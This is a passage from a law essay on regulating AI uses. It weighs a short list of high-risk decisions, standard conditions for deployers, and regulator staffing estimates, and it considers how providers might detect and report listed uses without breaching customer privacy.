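A short list of uses would save the most. *AI Regulation*, an essay for a law review symposium, identifies ballooning scope as a practical problem shared by the leading proposals for AI rules. A list limited to decisions on benefits, jobs, loans and rental housing would cover uses where a mistake can do serious harm and the person affected usually can't choose another system. But a harmful use outside the list would need no notice until the regulator added it.

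Standard conditions would help with the uses that remain. After reviewing a few benefits agencies, the regulator could publish the conditions it normally imposes. An agency that accepted them could then file a short declaration and begin. In March 2026 the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) heard about a similar idea for chemicals, a draft that would match EPA's review periods to the complexity and risk of each submission.

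Suppose 800 of the 1,000 deployers accepted the standard conditions and a reviewer spent five hours on each declaration. If the other 200 notices still took 100 hours each, the total would be 24,000 hours, or 14 reviewers instead of 59. The regulator could turn the other 45 posts into inspector posts, enough to inspect all 800 deployers every year at 80 hours a visit. It should use at least some of the posts this way, because a declaration is worth little if nobody checks it. Any error in the standard conditions would also affect every agency that relies on them.

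Deployers could learn about the rule from their supply contracts. The model's provider would have to name the listed uses in its contract with a software firm, and the firm would have to do the same in its contract with the agency. An agency that began using the model to decide claims could then hardly plead ignorance, although the official typing the question may never have read the contract. Providers might also prohibit every listed use to protect themselves, as the EU's AI Act encourages. For an open-weight model, the developer could put the notice in the licence but wouldn't know who had read it.

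Providers hold the conversations, so they are well placed to report new uses, but a duty to report the uses they detect would produce many false alarms when those uses are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's million business customers use its model to decide benefits claims. A classifier that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would report 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. At an hour per report, about six staff at the regulator could check them all in a year, but the provider would have disclosed the activities of about 10,000 organisations that had done nothing to require a notice.

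The provider could instead send each flagged customer an automatic message explaining the rule and asking whether it applied. It would report a customer only if the customer confirmed the use and still failed to file. This would protect privacy better and would catch agencies that had overlooked the rule, but not those that lied or switched to a downloaded model. As with medical chatbots, the law would also have to protect providers from liability for the uses they reported.
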